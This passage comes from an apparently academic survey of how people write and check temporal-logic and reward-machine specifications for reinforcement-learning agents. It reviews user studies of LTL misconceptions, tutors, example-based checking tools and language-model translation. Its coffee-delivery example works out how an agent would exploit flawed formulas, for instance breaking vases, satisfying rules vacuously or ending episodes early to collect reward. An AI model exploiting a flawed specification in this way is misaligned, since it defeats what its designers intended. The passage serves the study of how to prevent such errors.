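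A reward machine can express this task by recording which side the robot took in the first corridor. An LTLf formula can also express it, since the task concerns the order of events within a single run. The two formalisms differ when rewards are graded, such as 1 for delivering coffee and mail and 0.6 for coffee alone. A single formula cannot make this distinction, but several formulas can if each has a number attached, and Camacho and colleagues translate such combinations into reward machines.

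Reward machines can also distinguish more histories than LTLf formulas. For example, a two-state machine can check whether the agent has visited the coffee station an even number of times, which no LTLf formula can do.

Both formalisms evaluate one run at a time, so they cannot express requirements on how the agent behaves across many runs, such as "use each corridor on half of the days" or "deliver the coffee with a probability of at least 95%". Any single run is compatible with these requirements, so no rule for accepting, rejecting or scoring individual traces can express them. Adding a stack or counter does not remove this limit.

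## What people get wrong when they write specifications

Software converts a formula into a reward whether or not the formula is right, so the agent learns the intended task only if people can write what they mean. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to test this after a research talk in which a roboticist who used LTL to plan robot movements made a mistake while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience knew some LTL. The researchers knew of no earlier in-depth study of how people misunderstand LTL.

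### Writing formulas and reading them

Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of tests over two years.

| Round | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (spring 2020) | 90 students on a university course in applied logic | answer other people's questions and contribute new ones |
| 2 (spring 2021) | 57 students on the same course | 19 questions |
| 3 (summer 2021) | 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | a random 9 of the questions each |
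| 4 (spring 2022) | 11 students from the same course | 19 questions, explaining their reasoning aloud |

Participants answered three types of question. They translated English sentences into LTL, as someone writing a specification does, and LTL formulas into English, as a reviewer would. From round 2 onwards, they also decided whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The questions in rounds 2 and 3 were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Round 4 used a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight, to see whether the errors would reappear in another setting.

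Experts who design such tests tend to overlook what confuses beginners, so the students wrote most of the questions in round 1. A program balanced new questions against those that had already produced disagreement. The researchers kept the most revealing questions for later rounds.

For the formulas in rounds 2 and 4, software checked whether each answer was equivalent to the correct one, so an unusual but correct formula did not count as an error. Two researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. They revised their list of categories 18 times and, in a final test on 28 formulas, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

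| Share of wrong answers | Round 2 (students) | Round 3 (researchers) | Round 4 (students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Participants made about twice as many errors in writing as in reading, but the true gap may be smaller. Reading errors are harder to detect, because someone can correctly translate "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" without revealing what they take "until" to mean. Also, 18 of the roughly 134 formulas counted as wrong in round 2 showed no misunderstanding of the logic, because they were correct for a different but sensible reading of the English. For instance, some participants took "blue will turn on" to imply that blue is off now. The 28% for researchers comes from only 58 formulas, two per person.

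Participants also had no tool to check what their formulas meant, so they probably made some errors that a working engineer would catch. But tools don't catch everything, because a person can build the same misunderstanding into both the formula and the system under test.

### What an agent would do with each mistake

None of the participants trained an agent on their formulas. But a formula determines which runs earn the reward, so we can work out from the operators' definitions what an optimal agent would do given each mistaken formula. The correct formula for the coffee task is F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration.

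The most common error in writing was to leave out "always". It appeared in 47 answers in round 2, in 7 of the researchers' answers and in 10 in round 4, and every question attracted it at least once in every round. In the coffee task it gives

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ ¬decoration

Without G, ¬decoration applies only to the first position of the trace. An agent that starts on an empty square meets this condition before it moves and can step on any decoration later. If a vase stands on the shortest route, the optimal agent breaks it.

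Leaving out "always" causes a different problem in a conditional rule. Suppose the vocabulary also contains *order*, which is true when somebody asks for coffee. The rule "whenever somebody orders, go to the office afterwards" is G(order → F office). Without the G, the rule applies only to an order at the very first step. If nobody orders then, order → F office is true whatever happens next, and the agent has completed the task by doing nothing. People can also leave out an inner G. "Once the alarm has sounded, stay out of the office for good" is G(alarm → G ¬office). Without the inner G, the rule becomes G(alarm → ¬office), which allows the agent to enter once the alarm stops.

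Leaving out "eventually" was less common in writing, with 10 answers in round 2, 3 in round 4 and none from the researchers. If someone writing the coffee task forgets the inner F, the formula becomes F(coffee ∧ office), which requires the agent to be at the coffee station and in the office at the same time. No square is both, so no behaviour earns the reward. This mistake is easier to notice than a missing G, because the agent never succeeds. But an agent with a correct formula also earns nothing until it first delivers coffee by chance, so a programmer may wait a long time before suspecting the formula.

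Other participants wrote the right condition but applied it at the wrong step. One error on the list is writing (x U y) ∧ F z in place of x U (y ∧ F z). If x is always true, this is the difference between F coffee ∧ F office, which allows the visits in either order, and F(coffee ∧ F office). Suppose, as before, that the agent can reach the station in four steps and the office five steps after that. If the office is only three steps from the start, visiting it first takes 3 + 5 = 8 steps instead of 9. With γ = 0.9, the wrong order is worth 0.9⁷, about 0.48, and the right order 0.43, so the optimal agent visits the office first, then walks to the coffee station and stops there.

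Some participants also assumed that the right-hand side of "and" or "implies" refers to the next step. For example, someone might want the agent to leave the coffee station immediately after arriving. The correct rule is G(coffee → X ¬coffee). Without the X, the rule becomes G(coffee → ¬coffee), which is equivalent to G ¬coffee and means the agent must never visit the station.

### Three misunderstandings of "until"

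The formula x U y ("x until y") requires y to happen at some point. About half of the students in round 2, nine of the eleven in round 4, and two of the researchers thought it could also be true if x held forever and y never happened. A different operator, "weak until", allows that.

Suppose someone wants to keep the agent out of the office unless it has been to the coffee station, and writes ¬office U coffee. This formula also requires the agent to visit the station, though the person may have meant only the restriction. An agent that stayed in the corridor would obey the restriction but not satisfy the formula. To satisfy it, an agent with other work to do would have to walk to the station in every run, even if nobody wanted coffee.

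Other participants expected x to stop as soon as y begins. This is often true in everyday English, where a motor that runs "until the robot arrives" presumably stops on arrival. In LTL, x can continue after y begins. If *carrying* means that the agent is holding coffee, an agent that brings the cup to the office and never puts it down satisfies *carrying* U *office*.

These two errors mostly appeared when participants read formulas or checked traces. When writing formulas, people more often misplaced "until" or added another operator to it. In round 2, 22 answers misused "always", "eventually" or "until", usually by adding one of them where it didn't belong. In the coffee task, a common version of this error is (G ¬office) U coffee. Unless the agent starts at the coffee station, this formula forbids it from ever entering the office, so it can't make the delivery.

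"Until" can also be the wrong operator. A person who wants to protect the decorations during the delivery might write ¬decoration U office, but this formula protects them only until the agent first enters the office. If the episode continues after the delivery, the agent can then break decorations without violating the formula. It can also end the protection early by entering the office without coffee, then take a shortcut through the decorations to the coffee station and back.

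### Experts, beginners and traces that end

In 2024, Greenman and colleagues reported five further deployments with more than 3,000 answers. Three tested how well people who already knew LTL understood LTLf, and two tested beginners on ordinary LTL.

| Group | People | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when describing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK students on a course about self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
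| the same course, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logics, and some of their colleagues | 24 | 34% | 20% |
| US students of embedded systems, before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| the same course, after a lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing percentages between groups, because the sets of questions differed. In these figures, specialists at a symposium on the subject wrote more wrong formulas than students did, but the two groups also worked under different conditions. The specialists answered a random selection of questions and had 15 minutes at the conference, although some finished later. The students did the test as homework shortly after a lecture on LTLf. The second test of embedded-systems students was harder than the first and had nearly twice as many translation questions, so the improvement may be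 larger than the drop from 66% to 63% suggests. Comparisons within a group are safer, and in all five groups people made more errors writing formulas than describing them.

The new data also contained mistakes that the 2022 categories had missed or grouped together. When Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula for "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote a version of F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step, but it doesn't restrict the earlier steps. If a person uses the same pattern to send an agent into the office exactly once, the agent can go in and out any number of times, provided that it eventually stays out. People who write this formula apparently expect F to pick out the first step at which *red* is true. Four of the researchers' answers in the earlier study contained the same error, and Greenman and colleagues found the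 same assumption in a published robotics paper.

Beginners sometimes read X X X red as "red for the next three steps", but it refers only to the third step from now. When asked to write that red cannot stay on for three steps in a row, they gave G ¬X X X red in eleven answers. With *office* in place of *red*, the formula would presumably be meant to stop the agent from lingering in the office, but it bans the agent from the office from position 3 of the trace onwards, which rules out the nine-step delivery.

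Traces that end cause additional trouble. Take a patrol rule in LTLf: whenever the agent is at station A, it must be at B on the next step and back at A on the step after. As a formula, this is

G(a → X(b ∧ X a))

Each visit to A requires another visit two steps later, so a finite trace can satisfy the formula only if the agent never visits A. Seven answers described a formula of this form as if some traces that visit A could satisfy it.

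Weak next removes this problem because it requires nothing at the last step, but it can create the opposite problem. One question described a blue light that starts on, is off in the second state and then alternates. Nine answers used weak next in a formula that also accepts a single-state trace. An agent that could end its own episode would stop after the first step and collect the reward.

The questions in both studies were about simple systems with three features that are on or off, and the participants had no practical task. Their error rates can't predict how often an experienced engineer with good tools would get a robot's specification wrong. But the formulas were short, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that longer ones cause further problems.

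### A tutor based on known mistakes

By 2024, the same group had put a free tutor online for people with a basic knowledge of logic. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe how it generates multiple-choice questions from the list of known errors. A program first generates a random formula and translates it into English. Then it applies rewriting rules, each of which imitates one misunderstanding, to produce the wrong options. Suppose the sentence requires that, each time the engine runs, the headlight is on at that moment or later. The correct formula is G(e → F h), and the rewriting rules turn it into

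- e → F h, for a person who leaves out "always";
- G(e → h), for a person who leaves out "eventually";
- F(e → h), for a person who confuses the two operators.

A wrong choice therefore suggests a particular misunderstanding. The tutor immediately explains how the chosen formula differs from the correct one. After at least five wrong answers, it also explains the learner's most likely misunderstanding in general terms, and it chooses later questions that give practice on the same point.

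By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23% of the answers were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 29% corresponded to a missing "always", 24% to other formulas that were weaker than intended, and 19% to a misuse of "always", "eventually" or "until". These shares resemble the earlier findings, but the tutor's design affects them. It detects only errors it has a rule for, and it gives people more questions about their weak points. Choosing from a list is also easier than writing a formula.

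The 2025 paper reports no learning gains. *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of talk slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, addresses the question with a statistical model that relates the chance of a correct answer to the individual student, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions answered so far. A rising curve would show that people answer more questions correctly as they practise. It could not separate the effect of the tutor from that of the course they were taking at the same time, and it would not show whether they write better formulas afterwards.

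### Goals compared with reward numbers

Everybody in the LTL studies had some training in logic or programming. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested members of the public, most of whom had never taken an AI course. The study compared two simpler ways of specifying a task. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, while a reward is a table that can give a score to each combination of a fact and an action.

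In the main specification study, 15 people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions. Rani and colleagues compared the goals with a correct list. For each reward, they computed the best behaviour and checked whether it matched the video.

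They expected goals to be easier, but only 8 of the 45 goals were correct (18%), compared with 21 of the 45 rewards (47%). The scoring somewhat favoured rewards, because it counted an incomplete goal as wrong but accepted four rewards that also made other behaviours optimal. Without those four, 38% of the rewards would be correct, still about twice the share of goals.

The most common mistake in the goals was including intermediate steps. After watching the robot pick up a suitcase, carry it and put it down, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal, along with where the suitcase should end up. These can't both be true at the end, so no plan can reach the goal. About three quarters of the wrong goals contained facts that didn't belong, and very few left out a necessary one.

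Rani and colleagues then ran two follow-up studies to find out why. In the first, animations in the videos showed when a fact stopped being true. Five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In the second, 15 people did only the suitcase task and gave scores to facts alone, not to combinations of facts and actions. They got two thirds of the goals and two thirds of the rewards right.

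The first follow-up suggests that many people had not noticed which facts were still true at the end of the video, though five participants are too few to settle this. Rani and colleagues interpret the second follow-up as a sign that actions had helped people write rewards in the main study. This is hard to establish by comparing the two, because the second follow-up had one task instead of three, and people wrote correct rewards more often in it than in the main study.

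Participants still strongly preferred goals, so how easy a format feels is a poor guide to how well people use it. In the main study, 13 of the 15 found goals easier to specify and 11 found them more intuitive. Rewards took about 1.8 times as long to write and scored 12.7 on a workload scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Another 15 people chose which of three videos matched a given goal or reward. They were about equally accurate with both (93% for goals and 91% for rewards), but most again found goals easier.

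### Would temporal languages have helped?

A goal that lists only final facts can't include an intermediate step, but a temporal formula or a reward machine can. If *holding* means that the robot has the suitcase and *delivered* means that the suitcase is at its destination, then writing F(holding ∧ F delivered) corrects the most common mistake. The participants seem to have described the task as a sequence of events, as one would to another person, and a reward machine is a diagram of such a sequence.

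However, this is an inference. Rani and colleagues suggest reward machines as a subject for future work, but did not ask anyone to write one. Watching a video may also have encouraged people to narrate it, which they might not do for a task they had thought of themselves. People can also make mistakes about order when a language lets them express it, as the LTL studies show.

The LTL writers often left out an operator and so required too little, while Rani and colleagues' participants more often required too much, even in specifications that were correct. The interface may be one reason for the difference. People who select facts from a visible list can easily include one too many, while people who start from an empty line have nothing to remind them that "always" is missing.

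All the tasks were small and predictable, and people could see every relevant fact. In a real building, whoever writes the specification first has to think of including the decorations. Rani and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary for these reasons.

Rewards can also contain oversights and inaccuracies even when reinforcement-learning experts write them. Rani and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Booth, Knox and others, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, as evidence of this. Its subtitle refers to two faults, overfitting and invalid task specifications. The bonus of 0.1 for reaching the coffee station appears to be a fault of the second kind, because the best policy for it never delivers coffee. An LTL author who forgets "always" makes a comparable mistake, but a reviewer or a program can look for it in the formula, while the problem with the bonus is hard to see without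 working out the discounted returns.

### Templates, better syntax and examples

One way to prevent writing errors is to give people specification patterns, which are ready-made formulas with gaps. For example, the pattern "whenever α holds, eventually β will" stands for G(α → F β). The person fills in only α and β, so they cannot forget the G. Greenman and colleagues recount in their 2022 study that Dwyer and others collected such patterns from industrial and academic examples, and that Menghi and others derived patterns for robot missions from hundreds of requirements in ordinary language. Rajhans and others worked with industry partners on templates that people use through a graphical tool.

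For the coffee task, a pattern for visiting two places in order would supply the nested F, but the person still has to recognise that order matters and pick the right pattern. In 2024, Greenman and colleagues observed that researchers working on patterns, design tools and alternative languages had addressed mistakes people might make without studying what people actually misunderstand. They mention two user studies that compare LTL with similar languages, but neither focuses on why people make errors.

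A change in syntax can also help. The students in round 2 wrote their formulas in Electrum, where the operator X was written "after". Some used the word as in English and wrote "red after (not red)". Electrum accepted this as "red and after (not red)", which nobody intended. The course then renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to reduce the confusion. The board of Alloy, the modelling language on which Electrum is based, agreed to make such formulas syntax errors.

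A more ambitious approach lets people judge examples without writing a formula at all. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present a tool called PICK, which starts from several candidate formulas for the same English description. Suppose the candidates are F(coffee ∧ F office) and F coffee ∧ F office. The tool looks for traces on which they differ and might show two to the user:

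- {coffee}, { }, {office}
- {office}, { }, {coffee}

Both formulas accept the first trace, but only F coffee ∧ F office accepts the second. A user who approves the first and rejects the second votes against that formula without having to read it. By default, PICK eliminates a candidate after two votes against it and requires at least one approved example before it selects a winner. If PICK eliminates every candidate, either none was right or the user's answers were inconsistent.

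Prasad and colleagues tested the tool with online participants who had some programming experience and knew basic Boolean logic. The participants in the LTL test had essentially no knowledge of LTL, and the candidates were answers from the earlier studies of misconceptions. Prasad and colleagues report that these novices matched people with training in the field. According to the team's slides, the novices needed a median of 8 to 13 judgements on problems with three to nine candidates. The result is promising, but choosing among existing formulas is easier than writing one, and someone or something has to supply a correct candidate first.

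The tool's effect is easier to measure for regular expressions, which are patterns for strings of text. One group of 50 people chose directly from a list of candidate expressions, and two other groups of 50 judged examples instead. On a problem about strings of the letters *a* and *b*, 22% of the first group found the right expression, compared with 60% and 72% of the other two. When none of the candidates was correct, 26% of the first group noticed, compared with 70% and 66% of the others. A third problem, about the names of variables, showed no significant difference. Even among the 13 people in the first group who regularly used regular expressions, none solved both of the problems on which their group did worst.

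People who judge traces don't have to understand "until" or remember to write "always", but their judgments can't reveal that a proposition such as *decoration* is missing from the vocabulary.

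## Whether people can check a specification by reading it

Mistakes in a formula would matter less if somebody could find them before training starts. Many researchers expect this to be easy because they consider formal specifications interpretable, meaning that a person can read one and see how a system that follows it will behave. They usually argue that a formula is short and each of its symbols has a defined meaning, whereas a neural network has many parameters that mean nothing individually.

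Checking a specification by reading it is a form of validation, in which somebody judges whether a system that satisfies the specification would do what people want. Engineers distinguish this from verification, in which they establish whether a system satisfies its specification. Software can often prove that it does. Verification doesn't catch a missing "always" in the coffee task, because an agent that breaks a vase on its way to the office still satisfies the faulty formula.

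### A claim without tests

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, but none used that research in designing its method. None tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. This is striking even though the search was narrow and would have missed a paper that called its formulas "readable".

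Some older studies tested people on Z, a language for specifying software. In one that Siu and colleagues describe, students in a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols, but only 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, then ran their own test with 62 adults. They recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and also invited experts from formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw a map of a small gridworld and a specification in STL. The blue team wins by fetching a flag and returning it to its home region while avoiding the red agents, which never move. The participant had to choose one of three answers:

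- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Participants first learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 of 60 cases, rated their confidence in every answer and earned extra money for correct ones. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols and came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented text with English words in place of the symbols, and a decision tree. Siu told MIT News (2023) that none was longer than a paragraph, which is far shorter than the rules of any real system.

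On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the 60 cases were valid.

### Why people approve bad specifications

Participants leaned towards answering "valid", both when a specification was valid and when it allowed the blue team to lose. As a result, they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss. The lean was large in both cases.

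Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reader who does this can miss the mistake in the coffee formula with the missing "always". The reader pictures the agent fetching coffee, walking around the vases and arriving at the office, and the formula looks correct because it is true of that run. To find the mistake, the reader has to picture a run in which a vase breaks and notice that the formula is true of that run too. An agent in training will find such a run by itself if it is shorter than the safe one.

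Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias in Greenman and colleagues' data, where participants decided whether a single trace satisfied an LTL formula. Those participants did better overall, but they had only two answers to choose from and all had some training in logic. In one of the three rounds, right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones when the trace satisfied the formula, but not when it didn't.

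Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 who knew the field well. These 13 were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence that a specification is correct is therefore weak evidence that it is.

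Participants tended to prefer the text format, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Similarly, Rani and colleagues found that people preferred goals to rewards but got goals wrong more often. Ratings are therefore weak evidence that people can check a specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated program specifications from 1 to 5, and gave those written by a language-model system about the same scores as the correct ones. This doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses two other aids for non-experts, short explanations that link each part of a requirement to a part of the formula and pictures of the formula as a timeline. These may work better than the text format because they relate the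 formula to the original wish, but only a test with deliberately wrong formulas could establish that.

The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect on accuracy either, although errors rose slightly with both. Since all the formulas were short, the experiment can't show how people cope with long ones.

### Asking people to draw examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning as a remedy, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. The blue agent in this experiment had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants judged ten pairs of a map and a specification as either valid or invalid.

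The experiment had 55 participants. Four of them explained their thinking aloud, and the researchers analysed their sessions separately. The rest formed three groups. One group only read the specifications. The other two also had to draw paths on the map before answering. They had to draw three permitted paths that win before answering "valid", or one permitted path that loses before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that violated the specification.

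| Group | People | Gave up | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| drawing paths | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| drawing paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The accuracies and times exclude people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant, even though drawing took about twice as long. Each group had only about 14 people left, so the experiment could easily have missed a true benefit of ten points. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracies between 60% and 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

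Some people misread the specifications. In the group without feedback, 34% of the drawn paths broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. But people who read a specification correctly could still misjudge whether it was valid. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn permitted paths than people who rejected it. They understood the rules well enough to draw three permitted winning paths, and took these as evidence that every permitted path wins. Some of the people who correctly rejected a specification may have been lucky, because the losing path they drew was one the specification ruled out. The instructions may also have encouraged wrong approvals, because three winning paths don't show that all permitted paths win, while one permitted losing path is enough to show that a specification is invalid.

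One participant used a better strategy. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and looked for a way to get it caught. If there was none, they checked whether it could still run out of time.

The rise from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024 does not show that active learning worked, because the group that only read the specifications scored 62%. The second experiment also offered two answers instead of three, so guessing would score 50% on average rather than 33%. It used a different game and different people, and it excluded those who gave up. Its formulas were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols, which should, if anything, have made the task harder.

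### What the experiments leave open

A participant could understand every part of a specification and still answer wrongly, because the right answer depends on all the permitted paths on a particular map. With four possible moves per step, there are 4³⁰ sequences of thirty moves, more than 10¹⁸. Wrong answers therefore aren't enough to conclude that people can't understand temporal formulas. Explaining one short formula in English is easier, but the students tested by Greenman and colleagues still made mistakes in about a quarter of their answers.

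The experiments also gave participants somebody else's goal in an unfamiliar game. Hurley and colleagues chose precise rules for winning so that every question had a correct answer, and treated these rules as a stand-in for wishes that are hard to write down. A person who specifies a task for their own office knows where the vases are and cares about them, which might help them check the specification. But they would also have a longer specification to check and a vaguer idea of success.

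Still, whoever approves a specification for training needs to know about more than one good run. A trained agent won't produce every behaviour that the specification permits, because it looks for the one with the highest return. If all the vases stand far from the shortest route, a formula that allows the agent to break them may do no harm. But that depends on the layout of the floor, so nobody can tell from the formula alone. Software is much better than people at working out what a specification leads to on a particular floor.

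### Consistency and vacuity

A consistency check determines whether any trace can satisfy the formula. Software builds the automaton and searches for a path from the initial state to an accepting one. For example, a programmer who forgets the inner "eventually" in the coffee task writes F(coffee ∧ office). This formula passes the check because nothing in it prevents both propositions from being true at once. If the programmer adds G ¬(coffee ∧ office), which states that no square is both a coffee station and the office, the search finds no accepting path and the software can report the problem. With a model of the map as well, the same kind of search can identify the cases in the capture-the-flag experiment in which no plan satisfies the specification.

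A vacuity check looks for formulas that are true for a trivial reason, such as a "whenever" rule whose condition never arises. For the patrol rule over finite traces, G(a → X(b ∧ X a)), the software adds F a, "the agent visits A at some point", and searches for a trace that satisfies both formulas. It finds none, so the agent can obey the rule only by never visiting A, which some participants in the 2024 study by Greenman and colleagues overlooked. Software can run a similar check on recorded runs. If nobody ordered coffee in any of them, the rule G(order → F office) was true throughout, but the recordings don't show whether the agent responds to orders.

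The coffee formula with the missing "always" passes both checks, since it is consistent and each of its parts has an effect. To catch this mistake, the person has to state a second property, such as "no run contains *decoration*", and have the software search for a run that satisfies the formula but violates the property. It could return

{ }, {decoration}, {coffee}, {office}

This works only if the person thinks of the decorations when writing the second property.

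### Judging examples instead of formulas

The clearest evidence that such tools help people comes from PICK, the 2026 tool that asks users to judge examples. Prasad and colleagues tested it on regular expressions and on access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what with which files or machines. In the policy test, one group of 50 people read four candidate policies and chose one. Two other groups of 50 judged example requests, one with the candidates visible and the other with them hidden. The table gives the share of people who ended up with the correct policy.

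| Subject of the policy | Reading only | Examples, candidates visible | Examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| financial and legal documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

For the first policy, both groups that judged examples did significantly better than the readers. For the second, only the group that could also see the candidate policies did significantly better, and for the third, the differences were not significant. The two groups that judged examples did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three policies. The experiment therefore detected little benefit from reading the specification once people had well-chosen examples.

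The results for LTL are harder to interpret. Fifty novices judged traces for three problems and reached the correct formula in 56% of cases, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in the two earlier studies of misconceptions. The novices had a clear advantage on only one problem, "red is on in exactly one state", and their task was easier because they did not have to write a formula.

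PICK takes its examples from disagreements between candidates, so it needs several of them. Hurley and colleagues suggest another source. In STL, software can calculate the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. For the rule "always stay at least one metre from the vase", the margin is

minₜ (d(t) − 1),

where d(t) is the distance to the vase in metres at time t. A run that comes within 1.05 metres has a margin of 0.05, which makes it a borderline case and a good one to show to a person. Software can already generate examples from a single formula. The researchers behind *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used a program called STL Debugger, which displays the meaning of a formula and produces sample signals, while they were writing formulas for driving scenarios. They found it useful despite their background in logic, but this is their own experience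 and not a test on other users.

### Watching the trained agent

After training, people can also check the behaviour itself. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system for searching recorded clips of an agent. The user selects from menus what should be true at the start of a clip, at the end and along the way. The system turns these choices into an LTLf formula and uses an automaton to find matching clips. For the coffee task, a user could ask for clips that start at the coffee station, end in the office and include a step onto a decoration. If the recordings include the agent breaking vases, the user will see it happen, even if the training formula allowed it.

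Amitai and colleagues tested the system with a driving simulation and the video game *Frogger*. In a first study, people without expert knowledge could understand and formulate queries. In a second, participants with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in agents, and did better with the system than with a fixed selection of clips. They also formed and tested their own hypotheses about the agent's behaviour. Temporal logic may be easier to use for queries because the menus offer only a simple part of the language, and a user who gets unhelpful clips from a badly chosen query can correct it at once.

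Recordings may not contain rare failures. An agent that breaks a vase in 1% of its runs has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 300 simulated runs without breaking one. A program can monitor far more runs than a person can watch, but if it checks them with the formula used in training, it will repeat the formula's mistakes, such as counting a run with a broken vase as a success. Somebody therefore has to write a separate test or watch some of the runs.

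Simulators could also help people notice gaps in their vocabulary. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that tests robots against formal specifications and automatically finds the objects and measurable signals in the simulator. Other such tools require somebody to name the relevant objects and facts in advance. If the simulated office contained vases, the tool would presumably list them, which would remind the person to include *decoration*. But if the simulator's builder had also forgotten the vases, the agent could pass every test and still break one in the real office.

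## Translating ordinary language into a specification with language models

Most people would rather say "bring me coffee and avoid the decorations" than write F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can translate the sentence into a formula or a reward machine. The user then doesn't have to remember to include "always" or nest one "eventually" inside another, which people in the LTL studies often failed to do. But the model can make the same mistakes, and a user who can't read LTL would struggle to notice them.

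### From a sentence to a trained agent

The sentence passes through several steps before it affects the agent, and a mistake can enter at each of them.

| Step | In the coffee task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a person writes a sentence | "bring me coffee and avoid the decorations" | it omits something the person cares about, or has several readings |
| a person or a language model lists the propositions | *coffee*, *office*, *decoration* | an important fact is missing |
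| the language model writes a formula or reward machine | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | the operators express a different task |
| code or a classifier detects the propositions | *coffee* is true on the coffee station's square | the detector reports *coffee* on other squares too |
| the agent trains on the resulting reward | the agent learns a route | it never finds the reward, or it exploits an earlier mistake |

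*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) names three of the tasks involved. Lifting picks out the phrases in a sentence that stand for propositions. Translation turns the sentence into a formula. Grounding matches each proposition to a condition that the environment can report. In one warehouse example, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock).

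A formula with the right logical structure can still specify the wrong task if its terms are grounded incorrectly. In the coffee formula, "me" is taken to mean the person in the office. If that person is in a meeting room, the agent will deliver the coffee to the wrong place every time, even though it satisfies the formula.

### Two translators from 2023

Cosler and others built nl2spec, in which a language model splits a requirement into fragments and translates each one separately. The user can correct a fragment and have the language model try again. For the coffee task, the fragments might be

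- "bring me coffee": F(coffee ∧ F office)
- "avoid the decorations": G ¬decoration

If the tool translated the second fragment as ¬decoration, the user would have to repair only that short piece. The missing "always" is probably easier to see there than in the whole formula, but the user still has to read LTL. English and colleagues point out that the tool also expects a sentence whose propositions somebody has already identified, and a dictionary that links a phrase such as "grant 1" to a proposition g₁.

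NL2TL, by Chen and others, includes the lifting step. GPT-3.5 first replaces the phrases that stand for propositions with placeholders, and a smaller network then translates the result, so the smaller network only has to learn temporal structure. English and colleagues give the example "You have an apple until you eat it", which becomes "prop1 until prop2" and then prop1 U prop2. This word-for-word translation adds the requirement that the apple is eventually eaten, which the original sentence arguably doesn't contain.

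### One instruction, two formulas

"Bring me coffee and avoid the decorations" leaves open how long the agent has to avoid them. If it has to do so for as long as the trace lasts, the right formula is the familiar one:

A: F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

If the person only meant the delivery, the right formula is

B: ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office))

Formula B requires the agent to reach the coffee station and then the office, without stepping on a decoration on the way to either. After that, it permits anything, as the reward machine for the coffee task does.

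| Trace | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, {office} | true | true |
| {decoration}, {coffee}, {office} | false | false |
| {coffee}, {office}, {decoration} | false | true |

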